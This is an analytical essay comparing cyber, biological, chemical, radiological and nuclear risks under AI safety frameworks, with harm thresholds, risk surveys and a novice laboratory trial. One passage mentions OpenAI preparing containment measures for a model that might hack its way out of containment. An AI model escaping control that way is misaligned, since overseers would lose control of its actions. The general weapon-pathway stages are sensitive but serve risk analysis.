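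### Persuasion and dirty bombs under OpenAI's criteria

OpenAI published no verdicts on persuasion or radiological weapons, so the table gives plausible ones. It also includes cyberattacks at the "High" level for comparison.

| Criterion | Persuasion | Radiological weapons | Cyberattacks at "High" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable | Partly | Probably | Yes |
| Severe | Only in extreme cases | Doubtful for deaths, possible for economic damage | Yes, mainly through economic damage |
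| Net new | Yes, in cost and scale | Doubtful | Yes, in scale |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Usually not | Yes | Often not |

OpenAI's brief explanation for dropping persuasion refers to its definition of severe harm, which counts only deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. A stolen election, however serious, would not meet that definition by itself. Testers can also measure whether a model changes people's opinions much more easily than whether that change would lead to severe harm. The exclusion is therefore justified for ordinary propaganda.

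OpenAI's 2023 "Critical" threshold for persuasion, however, described an extreme case, a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI called this "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states", and a model that could control states could presumably start a war.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi looked for a technical basis for the exclusion and found only the fifth criterion. He accepts its general purpose, since a harm that people can deal with after it starts is less urgent. But he objects that people may not try to undo successful persuasion, because it has persuaded them not to. That seems right for a sufficiently persuasive model, although it doesn't show that any model is close to that level.

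OpenAI could answer that it reviews its categories periodically and can restore persuasion if the danger grows. thezvi replies that a preparedness framework should track risks long before they become problems. He has the better of this exchange, mainly because OpenAI had a cheaper option available. A Research Category doesn't have to meet the five criteria and only needs the potential to cause or contribute to severe harm. Persuasion surely has that, so leaving it off the tracked list is defensible, but leaving it off the research list is much harder to justify. (Help Net Security still listed persuasion among the framework's areas in August 2026, so at least one trade publication seems to have missed the change.)

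Comparing persuasion with cyber also raises a problem for OpenAI. Its main concern about cyber at the "High" level is a much larger volume of existing kinds of attack. This harm builds up over months, and many victims can restore their systems from backups. If OpenAI responded by citing attacks on power grids, which people feel immediately, it would be judging cyber by its worst cases and persuasion by its typical ones.

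Putting radiological weapons on the research list is reasonable, but OpenAI's published reasoning doesn't support it. Contamination is immediate, and evacuating and cleaning up a city centre might cost enough to count as severe. It is more doubtful that the danger is net new. The hard part is getting radioactive material, so a model might not add much. OpenAI did not make this argument. It called radiological risks "related but distinct" and prioritized nuclear research because nuclear harm would probably be much greater. That explains why nuclear risks rank higher, but not why radiological risks are on the research list. thezvi, who objected to most of the other changes, found this one acceptable.

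The criteria may not last in this form, since OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework.

### Risks that nobody has listed

All five arguments start from known dangers. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined how twelve companies deal with unknown ones and found that the companies mostly do not address them.

The researchers, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fell into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. A framework got 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% for meeting the highest standard. Two other researchers checked the initial scores for consistency.

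| Company | Overall score | Risk identification |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |
| *Median* | *18%* | *16%* |

Nine of the twelve companies scored 0% on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and none scored above 10%. Few explained why they had left out known risks. OpenAI and Meta published criteria for including a risk but did not explain how the excluded risks failed to meet them.

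The low overall scores partly reflect the deliberately aspirational standard that Stelling and colleagues chose. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored only 54%. They assessed what the frameworks promise, which may differ from what the companies do, and a framework could score highly for a promise even if the process behind it was poor. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third. They scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced.

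The finding about unknown risks is more reliable than the ranking because it rests mostly on commitments that are entirely absent. Meta and Cohere are partial exceptions. Each scored 50% on having a process to find new kinds of risk *after* release, and Meta scored 75% on using such discoveries to update its assessments.

In its 2023 framework, OpenAI acknowledged that its list of risk categories was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and set up a continuing search for "unknown unknowns". In the 2025 version, it dropped the search and promised to update the categories as it learns more. thezvi objects that this means waiting until a risk is known, whereas the 2023 framework treated unknown risks as a threat in their own right.

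A threshold for an unknown risk is hard to define, and the 2023 framework did not set one. But a company can commit to a search without knowing what it will find, such as by paying outside experts to probe a model with no assigned topic. Regulation may bring back some of this open-ended searching, since the EU Code's list is only a minimum. One company's *Safety Security Framework* (2025) already includes a step for identifying additional systemic risks. This is all compatible with putting cyber and CBRN on the same list, but it is a reason to keep that list open to additions.

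### One list, different safeguards

The severity of these risks and the scarce expertise they require together make a good case for one list. Cyber and biology both meet these criteria, which pick out dangers that are large enough to need exceptional safeguards and that a model could plausibly make worse. Dual use and testability also support a common procedure, in which a developer measures a model's ability, compares it with a threshold and decides who may use it. Existing agencies are mostly a reason to divide the list into domains.

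Identical treatment would need much stronger premises. The harms would have to be of similar size, the same obstacle would have to hold attackers back in each domain, and the same safeguard would have to work equally well against all of them. OpenAI doesn't treat its own tracked categories as if this were true. At the "High" level, its framework calls for the following:

| Category | Security against theft of the model | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against misalignment |
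|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Yes | Before external release | None specified |
| Cybersecurity | Yes | For external release | For large-scale internal use |
| AI self-improvement | Yes | None specified | None specified |

Identical treatment makes most sense for the security of model weights, which is also the column that is the same throughout. A thief who copies a model's weights gets all of its abilities, so it hardly matters which category first made the model dangerous. The domain matters much more for safeguards against misuse, because a filter for questions about pathogens does nothing to stop a request for exploit code.

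OpenAI also prescribes the same response to all three categories at the "Critical" level: halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The response is the same mostly because OpenAI had not yet worked out the safeguards for each category. When it could not rule out in August 2026 that Astra had reached the Critical level in cyber, it drew up measures for a model that might hack its way out of containment, including isolated testing environments and restricted access to networks and tools. It paused the Astra work that did not meet those requirements.

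## How large a harm counts as extreme, and how the domains compare

OpenAI uses two definitions of very large harm, with very different thresholds. The voluntary *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe" harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote for regulators, includes any risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident.

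If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the gap is:

People: 2,000 ÷ 50 = 40

Money: $200 billion ÷ $1 billion = 200

The voluntary definition therefore sets the threshold about 40 times higher for deaths and 200 times higher for financial damage. The difference matters more for cyber than for biology, because cyberattacks mostly do financial damage. OpenAI says it chose a high threshold so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work deals with smaller harms.

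### Fifty people or a billion dollars

The lower figures come from California's statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. OpenAI's version mentions only deaths, so an attack that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would meet the statute's figure but not OpenAI's. The omission looks more like loose drafting than deliberate narrowing, since OpenAI says its definition "includes" the risks it lists, which leaves room for others.

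An earlier draft of California's law required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but a later Assembly analysis gives the final figure of 50. New York's original act required at least 100, according to the National Law Review, but the amending bill published by the New York State Senate adopted California's wording. Illinois has since passed a law with a definition that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls virtually identical to the other two. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's. None of these changes altered the $1 billion figure.

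The European Union has no comparable figure for harm. The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk of significant impact on the EU market, due either to a model's reach or to negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, that can spread at scale. Its main numerical threshold is for computing, and it presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Having no set figure for harm lets the EU cover harms that can't be measured in deaths or euros, such as a corrupted election, but it leaves each company to decide how severe a harm must be to count. OpenAI uses the *Frontier Governance Framework* for both California and the EU, so it in effect applies California's numbers to its European compliance.

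| Definition | People | Money | Dollars per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | $20 million |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 killed | $1 billion in property damage or losses | $20 million |
| Shevlane and colleagues (2023) | Tens of thousands killed | Hundreds of billions | $10 million |
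| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions in economic damage | $100 million |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | No figure | No figure | |

The last column divides the money threshold by the number of people, using the lowest figure that fits each phrase. Nobody presented these thresholds as the value of a life, and some count injuries as well as deaths, but the ratio shows how easily a purely financial disaster can qualify compared with a lethal one. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million when it assesses safety rules, and California's ratio is fairly close to that. OpenAI's voluntary definition sets a much higher bar for financial harm, requiring a cyberattack to do about $100 million in damage for every death that a biological attack would have to cause.

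### Sarin, anthrax, NotPetya and COVID-19

AI played no part in the events below, so they only test the size of harm that each definition requires.

In March 1995 members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. Thirteen people died, and a fourteenth died of her injuries in 2020. About 50 others suffered severe injuries. More than 5,000 people sought medical care, but many had mild symptoms or none. The dead and severely injured total a little over 60, which meets the threshold in the three state laws but not the figure of 100 in the earlier drafts. The attack would have reached 100 only if a court also counted many of the roughly 1,000 people with temporary eye problems as seriously injured. It clearly falls below both OpenAI's legal figure of 50 deaths and its voluntary figure.

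The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people in the United States and killed five of them. Those casualties are too few to meet any of the definitions, but an FBI document put the total damage at more than $1 billion. Some of this was clearly property damage, since spores contaminated dozens of buildings and a large mail centre in Washington stayed closed for more than two years. However, the sender posted the letters in two batches about three weeks apart. If each batch counts as a separate incident, the damage from each might well fall below $1 billion.

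NotPetya, the malware that spread from Ukraine in 2017, cost about $10 billion worldwide according to a White House estimate, with no known deaths. This is ten times the state figure and a twentieth of the lowest figure that fits OpenAI's voluntary definition. (The malware relied partly on an exploit that hackers had taken from the US National Security Agency and published two months earlier. SB 53 excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in substantially similar form, so a model that merely repeated the exploit would not have created a catastrophic risk under the statute, however large the bill.)

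COVID-19 gives a sense of the harm a pandemic can cause, whatever its origin. The World Health Organization estimated almost 15 million excess deaths by the end of 2021, and in early 2022 the International Monetary Fund projected $13.8 trillion in lost output through 2024.

| Event | Deaths | Money | Meets the state figures? | Meets OpenAI's voluntary figures? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo sarin attack, 1995 | 14 | | Yes, on deaths and serious injuries | No |
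| Anthrax letters, 2001 | 5 | Over $1 billion | Possibly, on money | No |
| NotPetya, 2017 | None known | About $10 billion | Probably, on money | No |
| COVID-19 | About 15 million by the end of 2021 | About $13.8 trillion | Yes, on deaths; almost certainly on money | Yes, on both |

Only the pandemic meets OpenAI's voluntary definition, and it exceeds the threshold thousands of times over. The state laws put the sarin attack in the same class as the pandemic, although the pandemic killed about a million times as many people. Their low threshold is reasonable because they mainly require developers to plan, publish and report, but it would be much less reasonable for a decision to stop developing a model.

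The harm in the other domains also varies widely. A well-funded group carried out the sarin attack, yet it killed fewer people than many train crashes. The 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands, so a large enough chemical release can meet OpenAI's voluntary definition. The atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed roughly 70,000 to 140,000 people by the end of 1945. A stolen radioactive source killed four people in Goiânia, Brazil, in 1987 and contaminated about 250. Scrap dealers opened that source by accident, and a terrorist could presumably do more harm, but the case supports Kallenborn's view that radiological weapons mostly cause disruption.

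### What counts as property

Most large cyberattacks would qualify as extreme only by their financial damage, so whether they qualify depends largely on which losses the law counts. SB 53 and New York's law both define property as "tangible or intangible property", so lost data and stolen digital money should both count. Without that definition, a developer could argue that erased data is not property and that NotPetya damaged very little.

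In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Although nobody was hurt, the loss would apparently count as catastrophic under California's definition if an AI model had carried out the theft without meaningful supervision.

Later that year a cyberattack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that grades cyber incidents, estimated the cost to the UK economy at £1.9 billion, which is more than the Bybit thieves took. But most of this was lost output at the company and its suppliers. Lost output is not damaged property on the natural reading, so the larger loss might not count.

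The same problem affects NotPetya. Much of the $10 billion was lost business at firms that couldn't ship goods or take orders. The attack would meet the state figure only if damage to machines, software and data made up more than a tenth of the total. It probably did, but the margin is smaller than it would be if the full $10 billion counted.

The earlier drafts in both states covered damage to "rights in money or property". This phrase might have made it easier to argue that purely financial losses count, although lost production would still have been hard to include. New York's law also expressly excludes a fall in the value of a company's shares. This is sensible, because a hacked company can lose several billion dollars in market value in a day and recover it within a month.

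OpenAI's voluntary definition avoids most of these arguments by referring to "economic damage", which plainly includes an idle factory. So its bar is 200 times higher, but it counts more of the loss. For an attack in which only a fifth of the cost was property damage, the effective gap would be 40 times:

California: $1 billion in property damage ÷ 0.2 = $5 billion in total cost

Gap: $200 billion ÷ $5 billion = 40

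### Estimates for biology and cyber

Past events show what each kind of harm can look like, but not how likely AI makes it. OpenAI warns that a novel biological agent at its "Critical" level could cause millions of deaths. For cyber at the same level, it mentions "catastrophe" from attacks on military or industrial systems but gives no figure.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 experienced forecasters to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 percent. It rose to 1.5 percent if an AI model could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory work, and fell back to about 0.4 percent if governments and companies also adopted strong safeguards on models and on orders for synthetic DNA. Further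 testing indicated that a model released in April 2025 could already troubleshoot at that level, years earlier than most of the experts had expected.

These numbers are opinions about something that has rarely or never happened. One possible precedent is the 1977 influenza, which many virologists trace to a laboratory or a vaccine trial and which killed several hundred thousand people by common estimates. One such event in a century would give a yearly rate of about 1 percent, so the experts' answers are not unreasonable. The fivefold increase is harder to check because it depends on how far a high score on a written test translates into success at a laboratory bench, and the experts may have been guessing about that. They were also wrong about how soon a model would reach the score, which is some reason to doubt their other guesses, but not to think those guesses were too high.

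Cyber risk is easier to estimate, according to *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo that followed an expert meeting convened by Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative. Insurers and security teams have long measured it, and companies report many attacks. Caputo and colleagues also expect small harms to appear before large ones, because attackers will use AI on weak systems before they can break hardened ones. Each small attack would then provide evidence of how much AI is changing the risk.

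This argument is much stronger for ordinary cybercrime than for the worst cases. An analyst can learn a lot about future ransomware attacks from thousands of past ones, but very little about a months-long blackout, which no cyberattack has caused. The early warning also fails if one new model is much better than its predecessors, or if a state keeps its best exploits hidden until a war.

In late 2025 researchers at SaferAI, the non-profit that scored the company frameworks, published nine quantitative models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. They broke each type of attack into steps, then used expert judgement and AI test results to estimate how an AI model would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage each successful attack does. Because every input is uncertain, they repeatedly drew random values from a range for each one to produce a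 spread of possible yearly losses.

The basic arithmetic is simple multiplication. With invented numbers, imagine 100 gangs that each make 200 attempts a year, succeed 1 percent of the time and do $2 million in damage per success:

100 × 200 × 0.01 × $2 million = $400 million

If an AI model doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 1.5 percent, the total triples:

100 × 400 × 0.015 × $2 million = $1.2 billion

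The attacks now cause more than $1 billion in damage a year, but no single attack causes more than $2 million. California's definition requires a single incident, so the attacks would not count unless a court treated the year's attacks as one incident. OpenAI's voluntary definition has no such requirement.

This makes the total cost of cybercrime important. Estimates vary widely because many victims don't report the crimes and some widely quoted figures come from companies that sell security products. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti estimated a range of roughly $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, intended as a baseline for AI risk assessment. If the true figure is $500 billion, an AI model that increased it by 40 percent would add $200 billion, enough to reach OpenAI's threshold even if no single attack was major news.

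The epidemic survey allows a very rough comparison between biology and cyber. Meeting the capability condition raised the median yearly risk by 1.2 percentage points. If each epidemic killed only 100,000 people, the expected increase would be 1,200 deaths a year, valued at about $16 billion using the American figure of $13 million per death. If each killed ten million, the increase would be 120,000 deaths a year, valued at about $1.6 trillion. The expected harm from biology could therefore be less than a tenth of the $200 billion in the cyber example or about eight times as much. The survey can't show which, because its question specified only that an epidemic kill more than 100,000 people. The comparison depends more on how large the worst outcomes are than on more precise probabilities.

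### One score for weapons and cyberattacks

Surveying the same experts about both domains would allow a better comparison. The largest recent candidate is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study in which participants answered anonymously, saw one another's answers and reasons, and could then revise their own. The study recruited 272 experts and asked them about 24 risks over the five years to late 2030. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss.

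The study treats cyberattacks and weapons as one risk, which covers malware, autonomous weapons, CBRN weapons and powerful explosives. On average, the experts gave it a 21 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments carried on as usual, and 12 percent if they took cost-effective precautions. More experts (27 percent) named it among their top three concerns than named any other risk.

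The 21 percent figure can't be used to determine whether cyber or biology is worse. An expert who thought cyberattacks had a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and weapons had 1 percent would give about the same answer as one who thought the reverse. The "dangerous capabilities" item, which scored 21.5 percent, doesn't help because it also includes both cyber-offence and weapons development. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges the overlap and lists as a limitation that the weapons item ranges from state weapons programmes to individuals misusing ordinary AI tools. The researchers kept the broad items because splitting them would have lengthened an already long survey.

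The severity scale causes a separate problem for cyber because it puts a million deaths and $100 billion in losses at the same level. That equates to $100,000 per death, a thousandth of the ratio in OpenAI's voluntary definition. A cyber disaster could therefore count as catastrophic at a size that OpenAI would not call severe, while an epidemic that killed 900,000 people would fall short on deaths alone. The researchers first set the financial bar at $10 billion but raised it after finding that some risks already did more damage than that every year. They did not raise the level below to match, so losses between $10 billion and $100 billion have no level. A risk that costs $10 billion a year falls in this gap, since it adds up to $50 billion over the study's five years.

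The probabilities may also be unreliable, because experts rated only risks in their own fields, which they may worry about more than other people do, and some had volunteered through a public form. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give much higher probabilities of extreme events than people with a record of accurate forecasting. They find their results consistent with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but a margin that wide would allow the 21 percent to be 2 percent.

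The results also look high when taken together. Experts gave at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe to 18 of the 24 risks. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be:

1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 0.85

Saeri and colleagues reasonably warn against this calculation, because the risks overlap and one disaster could count under several headings. The overlap also means that nobody can recover a probability for cyber or CBRN by adding and subtracting the published scores.

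The epidemic survey's higher estimate, 1.5 percent a year, comes to about 7 percent over five years, for a death toll a tenth of the Delphi study's. It seems reasonable to infer that the Delphi experts, who arrived at 21 percent, were more pessimistic about biology or thought that a large part of the risk came from other weapons or from financial damage. Some of the gap may also arise because the Delphi study reported averages, which a few very worried people can pull up, while the epidemic survey reported medians. Cyberattacks are the most obvious way to lose $100 billion without a million deaths, so they could plausibly account for much of the difference, though the data aren't enough to confirm this.

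### A certain billion or a rare trillion

Even perfect estimates of expected harm would not show the tail risk. Take two invented risks. Steady crime costs a country exactly $1 billion every year. A rare disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of costing $1 trillion, and otherwise costs nothing. The expected yearly losses are equal:

1 × $1 billion = 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

After ten years, steady crime has cost $10 billion. The chance that the rare disaster has not happened at all is:

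0.999^10 ≈ 0.990

| After ten years | Steady crime | Rare disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total loss | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Most likely total loss | $10 billion | Nothing |
| Chance of losing nothing | 0% | About 99% |
| Chance of losing at least $1 trillion | 0% | About 1% |

After ten years, ignoring the rare disaster would seem wise in 99 countries out of 100, but in the other one the disaster would have caused a hundred times as much loss as steady crime.

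A government can manage steady crime by trial and error. It can fund better police work or require companies to keep backups, then check whether losses fall. If a measure costs $50 million a year and reduces losses by a fifth, it saves $200 million, and the saving should appear in the figures quickly. Insurance works well because the losses are predictable and no single year can ruin the insurer. It would be a mistake to ban a useful technology just to prevent losses that companies can afford and recover from.

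These methods don't work for the rare disaster. Ten years without one provide almost no evidence that a precaution is working or that the original estimate was right. If the true risk were one in a hundred a year instead of one in a thousand, the chance of ten years without a disaster would still be about 90 percent. An insurer that collected $1 billion a year would need a thousand years of premiums to pay a single $1 trillion claim. The sensible policies are those a government adopts before anything goes wrong: limits on who can obtain the dangerous capability, safety margins, stockpiles, and plans to keep essential services running. Many of these will look like a waste of money in most decades.

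There is also a good argument for spending more on the rare disaster than on steady crime, despite the equal averages. A country can absorb a $1 billion loss by putting off a few projects. A trillion-dollar loss could close hospitals and bankrupt banks, and each further dollar lost hurts more than the one before. But tiny probabilities are easy to invent. If the true annual chance of the disaster is one in a million, the expected loss is only $1 million a year, and a government that spent $1 billion a year to prevent it would be neglecting people whom steady crime is certain to harm. Anyone who wants costly precautions against a rare disaster therefore needs to explain how it could happen, not just how bad it would be.

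A scheme that ranked risks only by expected harm would treat a likely small harm and an unlikely large one as the same if their expected harm were equal. Caputo and colleagues describe their proposed tiers as based on expected harm, but their illustrative matrix keeps likelihood and severity separate. In their example, society might accept an 85 percent chance of a fairly insignificant harm but not a 95 percent chance, and a 1 percent chance of a serious harm but not a 5 percent chance. Keeping likelihood and severity separate seems better, because it lets a regulator set a strict limit for very large harms without applying the same limit to small ones.

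Cyber risks include both steady crime and rare disasters, though broadly the typical cyber case is steady crime and the typical biological case is a rare disaster. Ransomware causes losses every week, while an attack that cut off power to a large region for months would be a rare disaster. Insurers already treat the two differently. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function.

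## How harm would come about in each domain

Deliberate harm on a large scale takes roughly six steps, and the attack fails if any of them fails. Someone has to want to cause the harm, learn how, obtain the materials, produce the weapon and deliver it, and the weapon then has to take effect.

The chances therefore multiply. With invented numbers, suppose that a would-be attacker has a 10 percent chance of learning what to do, a 20 percent chance of obtaining the materials, a 10 percent chance of producing a working weapon and a 50 percent chance of delivering it:

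0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.001

An AI model that raises an attacker's chance of learning what to do from 10 to 80 percent makes the attack eight times as likely, bringing its probability to 8 in 1,000. If the materials are so scarce that the chance of obtaining them is 1 in 100,000, the model still makes the attack eight times as likely, but the probability is only 4 in 10 million. The same uplift can therefore matter a great deal in one domain and hardly at all in another. It doesn't help an attacker who already knew what to do.

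How much a model can contribute to a step depends largely on whether the step requires physical work. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, pictures future AI as a kind of remote worker that can converse, write code, make plans and use the internet, but cannot do work that requires physical presence. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes CBRN and cyber risks identically on six of seven dimensions, including intent. The only difference is who acts, which is people for CBRN, while a cyberattack could in theory involve no human.

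### Biological weapons

| Stage | What a model can add | What else the attacker needs | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Little, beyond encouragement | A wish to kill indiscriminately | Family, police, intelligence services |
| Knowledge | Explanation, planning, troubleshooting | Enough background to spot bad advice | The model's developer |
| Materials | Information about what the work requires | A pathogen or the DNA to make one, equipment, somewhere to work | DNA suppliers, laboratories, culture collections |
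| Production | Advice during the work | Hands-on skill and time for failed attempts | Colleagues, biosafety officers, police |
| Delivery | Planning | Physical presence and an agent that survives release | Police, and sometimes the weather |
| Effect | Nothing that the attacker needs | For a contagious agent, very little | Public health agencies, hospitals, vaccine makers |

The person who sent the anthrax letters of 2001 had already passed most of these stages. Chin notes that investigators concluded the sender had sophisticated laboratory equipment and knew how to grow and process the spores. The FBI named a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory. A chatbot would have added almost nothing to that attack, but the concern is that it could help people who have the same intent and none of the training.

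Aum Shinrikyo, the group behind the Tokyo sarin attack, also tried to make biological weapons, but it lacked the right skills despite having intent and money. Its members released anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop in 1993, but they used a harmless vaccine strain, and nobody is known to have died. A good adviser might have caught the mistake, which is a reason to worry about AI models that could give such advice, although the group would still have had to find a dangerous strain.

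Chin classifies the CBRN pathway as linear, with each step leading to the next and no feedback. This suits anthrax, which rarely passes between people, but is a poor fit for contagious diseases, because each infected person can infect others and the harm can keep growing long after the attack.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Written tests can measure the knowledge stage, but production is harder to test. The most direct evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026). They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a laboratory on five tasks that together resembled making a harmless virus from its genetic sequence.

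The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Participants received a goal, a laboratory and an inventory that included irrelevant supplies, but no protocol. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

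The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Researchers' assumption for the core tasks | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecasters' prediction for the core tasks | 27.0% | 12.0% |

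The groups differed by one person on the main outcome, so the trial found no significant effect. But so few people finished that, by the researchers' calculation, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is decent evidence against the very large effect that many people expected and weak evidence against a moderate one.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that success on a typical task was about 1.4 times as likely with language models as without them. Given the assumptions of the analysis, the 95 percent credible interval ran from 0.74 (a moderate reduction) to 2.62 (more than a doubling), and the probability of some improvement was about 86 percent.

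The same analysis estimated an improvement of only 1.32 times for the sequence of three core tasks, with a similarly wide interval. The 1.42 figure cannot simply be compounded across the three tasks, which would give almost 2.9, because the tasks are not independent. Someone careful enough to succeed at one is more likely to succeed at the next.

Participants with models succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. For assembling DNA, however, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies, errors that novices would struggle to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single model, which makes sense for skills such as judging whether cells look healthy, because they are easier to learn by watching someone. Heavy users of the models did no better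 at growing cells than light users, and four in ten participants with models never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

The trial also left out several stages. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one continuous project, and they delivered nothing. A real attacker would therefore find the whole chain harder than these success rates suggest. On the other hand, a real attacker could work for longer than eight weeks, recruit helpers and practise with the models far more than the four hours of training that participants received. (The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, helped to fund the trial and advised on its design, though it had no authority over it.)

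### What newer models leave unknown

The trial's models included OpenAI's o3, which had already outscored most individual expert virologists on a written troubleshooting test. That score did not lead to many more finished experiments, which is a reason for caution about later models' even higher scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 56 percent on a set of virology questions on which 36 human experts averaged 22 percent. Astra scored 41 percent on another test, about fixing errors in published laboratory protocols, which is below the 54 percent that OpenAI uses to represent a strong expert.

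Astra may help novices more than the models of 2025 did. A model that makes fewer errors with DNA sequences would remove one of the obstacles that stopped people in the trial. Users have also had another year to learn how to get good answers. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate of the risk from advanced models, particularly models connected to tools that automate laboratory work.

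OpenAI calls wet-lab skill, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, one of the main bottlenecks to novices creating known biological threats. It treats Astra as "High" in biology and chemistry as a precaution, and says further laboratory studies could change that conclusion. This seems fair, because AI models now outscore many experts on written tests, but it remains uncertain how much of that ability a beginner could put to use in a laboratory.

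### Chemical weapons

Chemists have known how to make sarin and VX for decades, but a model could still explain the chemistry to someone without training, help plan the work or suggest why a batch failed.

The physical stages are more demanding. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to control important ingredients, and suppliers and customs officers can report suspicious orders. Production takes equipment, space and people willing to risk fatal exposure. Delivery depends on quantity, because a chemical does not multiply after release. Nerve agents usually take effect within minutes or hours, and emergency crews can save many victims if they recognise the poison and have antidotes.

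Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists and a purpose-built plant that reportedly cost about $30 million. In 1994 the plant's neighbours complained of fumes, and police later found chemical traces in nearby soil. When a newspaper reported the traces in January 1995, the group destroyed its stock. That March, members hurriedly made the sarin for the subway attack. It was impure and they released it crudely, which largely explains why it killed 14 people rather than hundreds.

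Better advice might well have improved the product, but the group would still have needed the plant and the purchases, and would still have had to deal with the fumes. The history also gives some support to chemical controls that do not stop an attack outright, because the group's exposure in January probably saved many lives in March, even though the police had not yet moved against it.

### Nuclear weapons

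In 1964, to test how much secrecy mattered, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked a few young physicists to design a nuclear weapon. They had doctorates but no weapons experience and no access to classified designs. In about three years they produced a design the laboratory considered credible. The experiment suggests that even then, knowledge was not the main obstacle for trained physicists. An AI model might shorten the time needed, or allow people with less training to attempt the work.

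A nuclear bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Making plutonium takes a reactor and a chemical separation plant, while enriching uranium takes an enrichment plant, and usually a government has to pay for these facilities. International inspectors monitor declared nuclear material, suppliers need licences to export specialised equipment, and intelligence agencies watch for construction and purchases. Turning the material into a weapon then requires precise engineering. Border guards with radiation detectors might catch a smuggled weapon, though shielding makes detection less reliable. After an explosion, emergency services can treat survivors but cannot reverse the destruction.

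The best place to stop a nuclear attack is therefore at the materials stage. Detection at that stage is good but imperfect. Inspectors missed most of Iraq's secret programme before the 1991 Gulf War. A model could also help a government with a programme like Iraq's more than any other actor, because such a government can produce the material and needs to solve a long series of engineering problems. It probably employs its own specialists, though, so the help could be modest.

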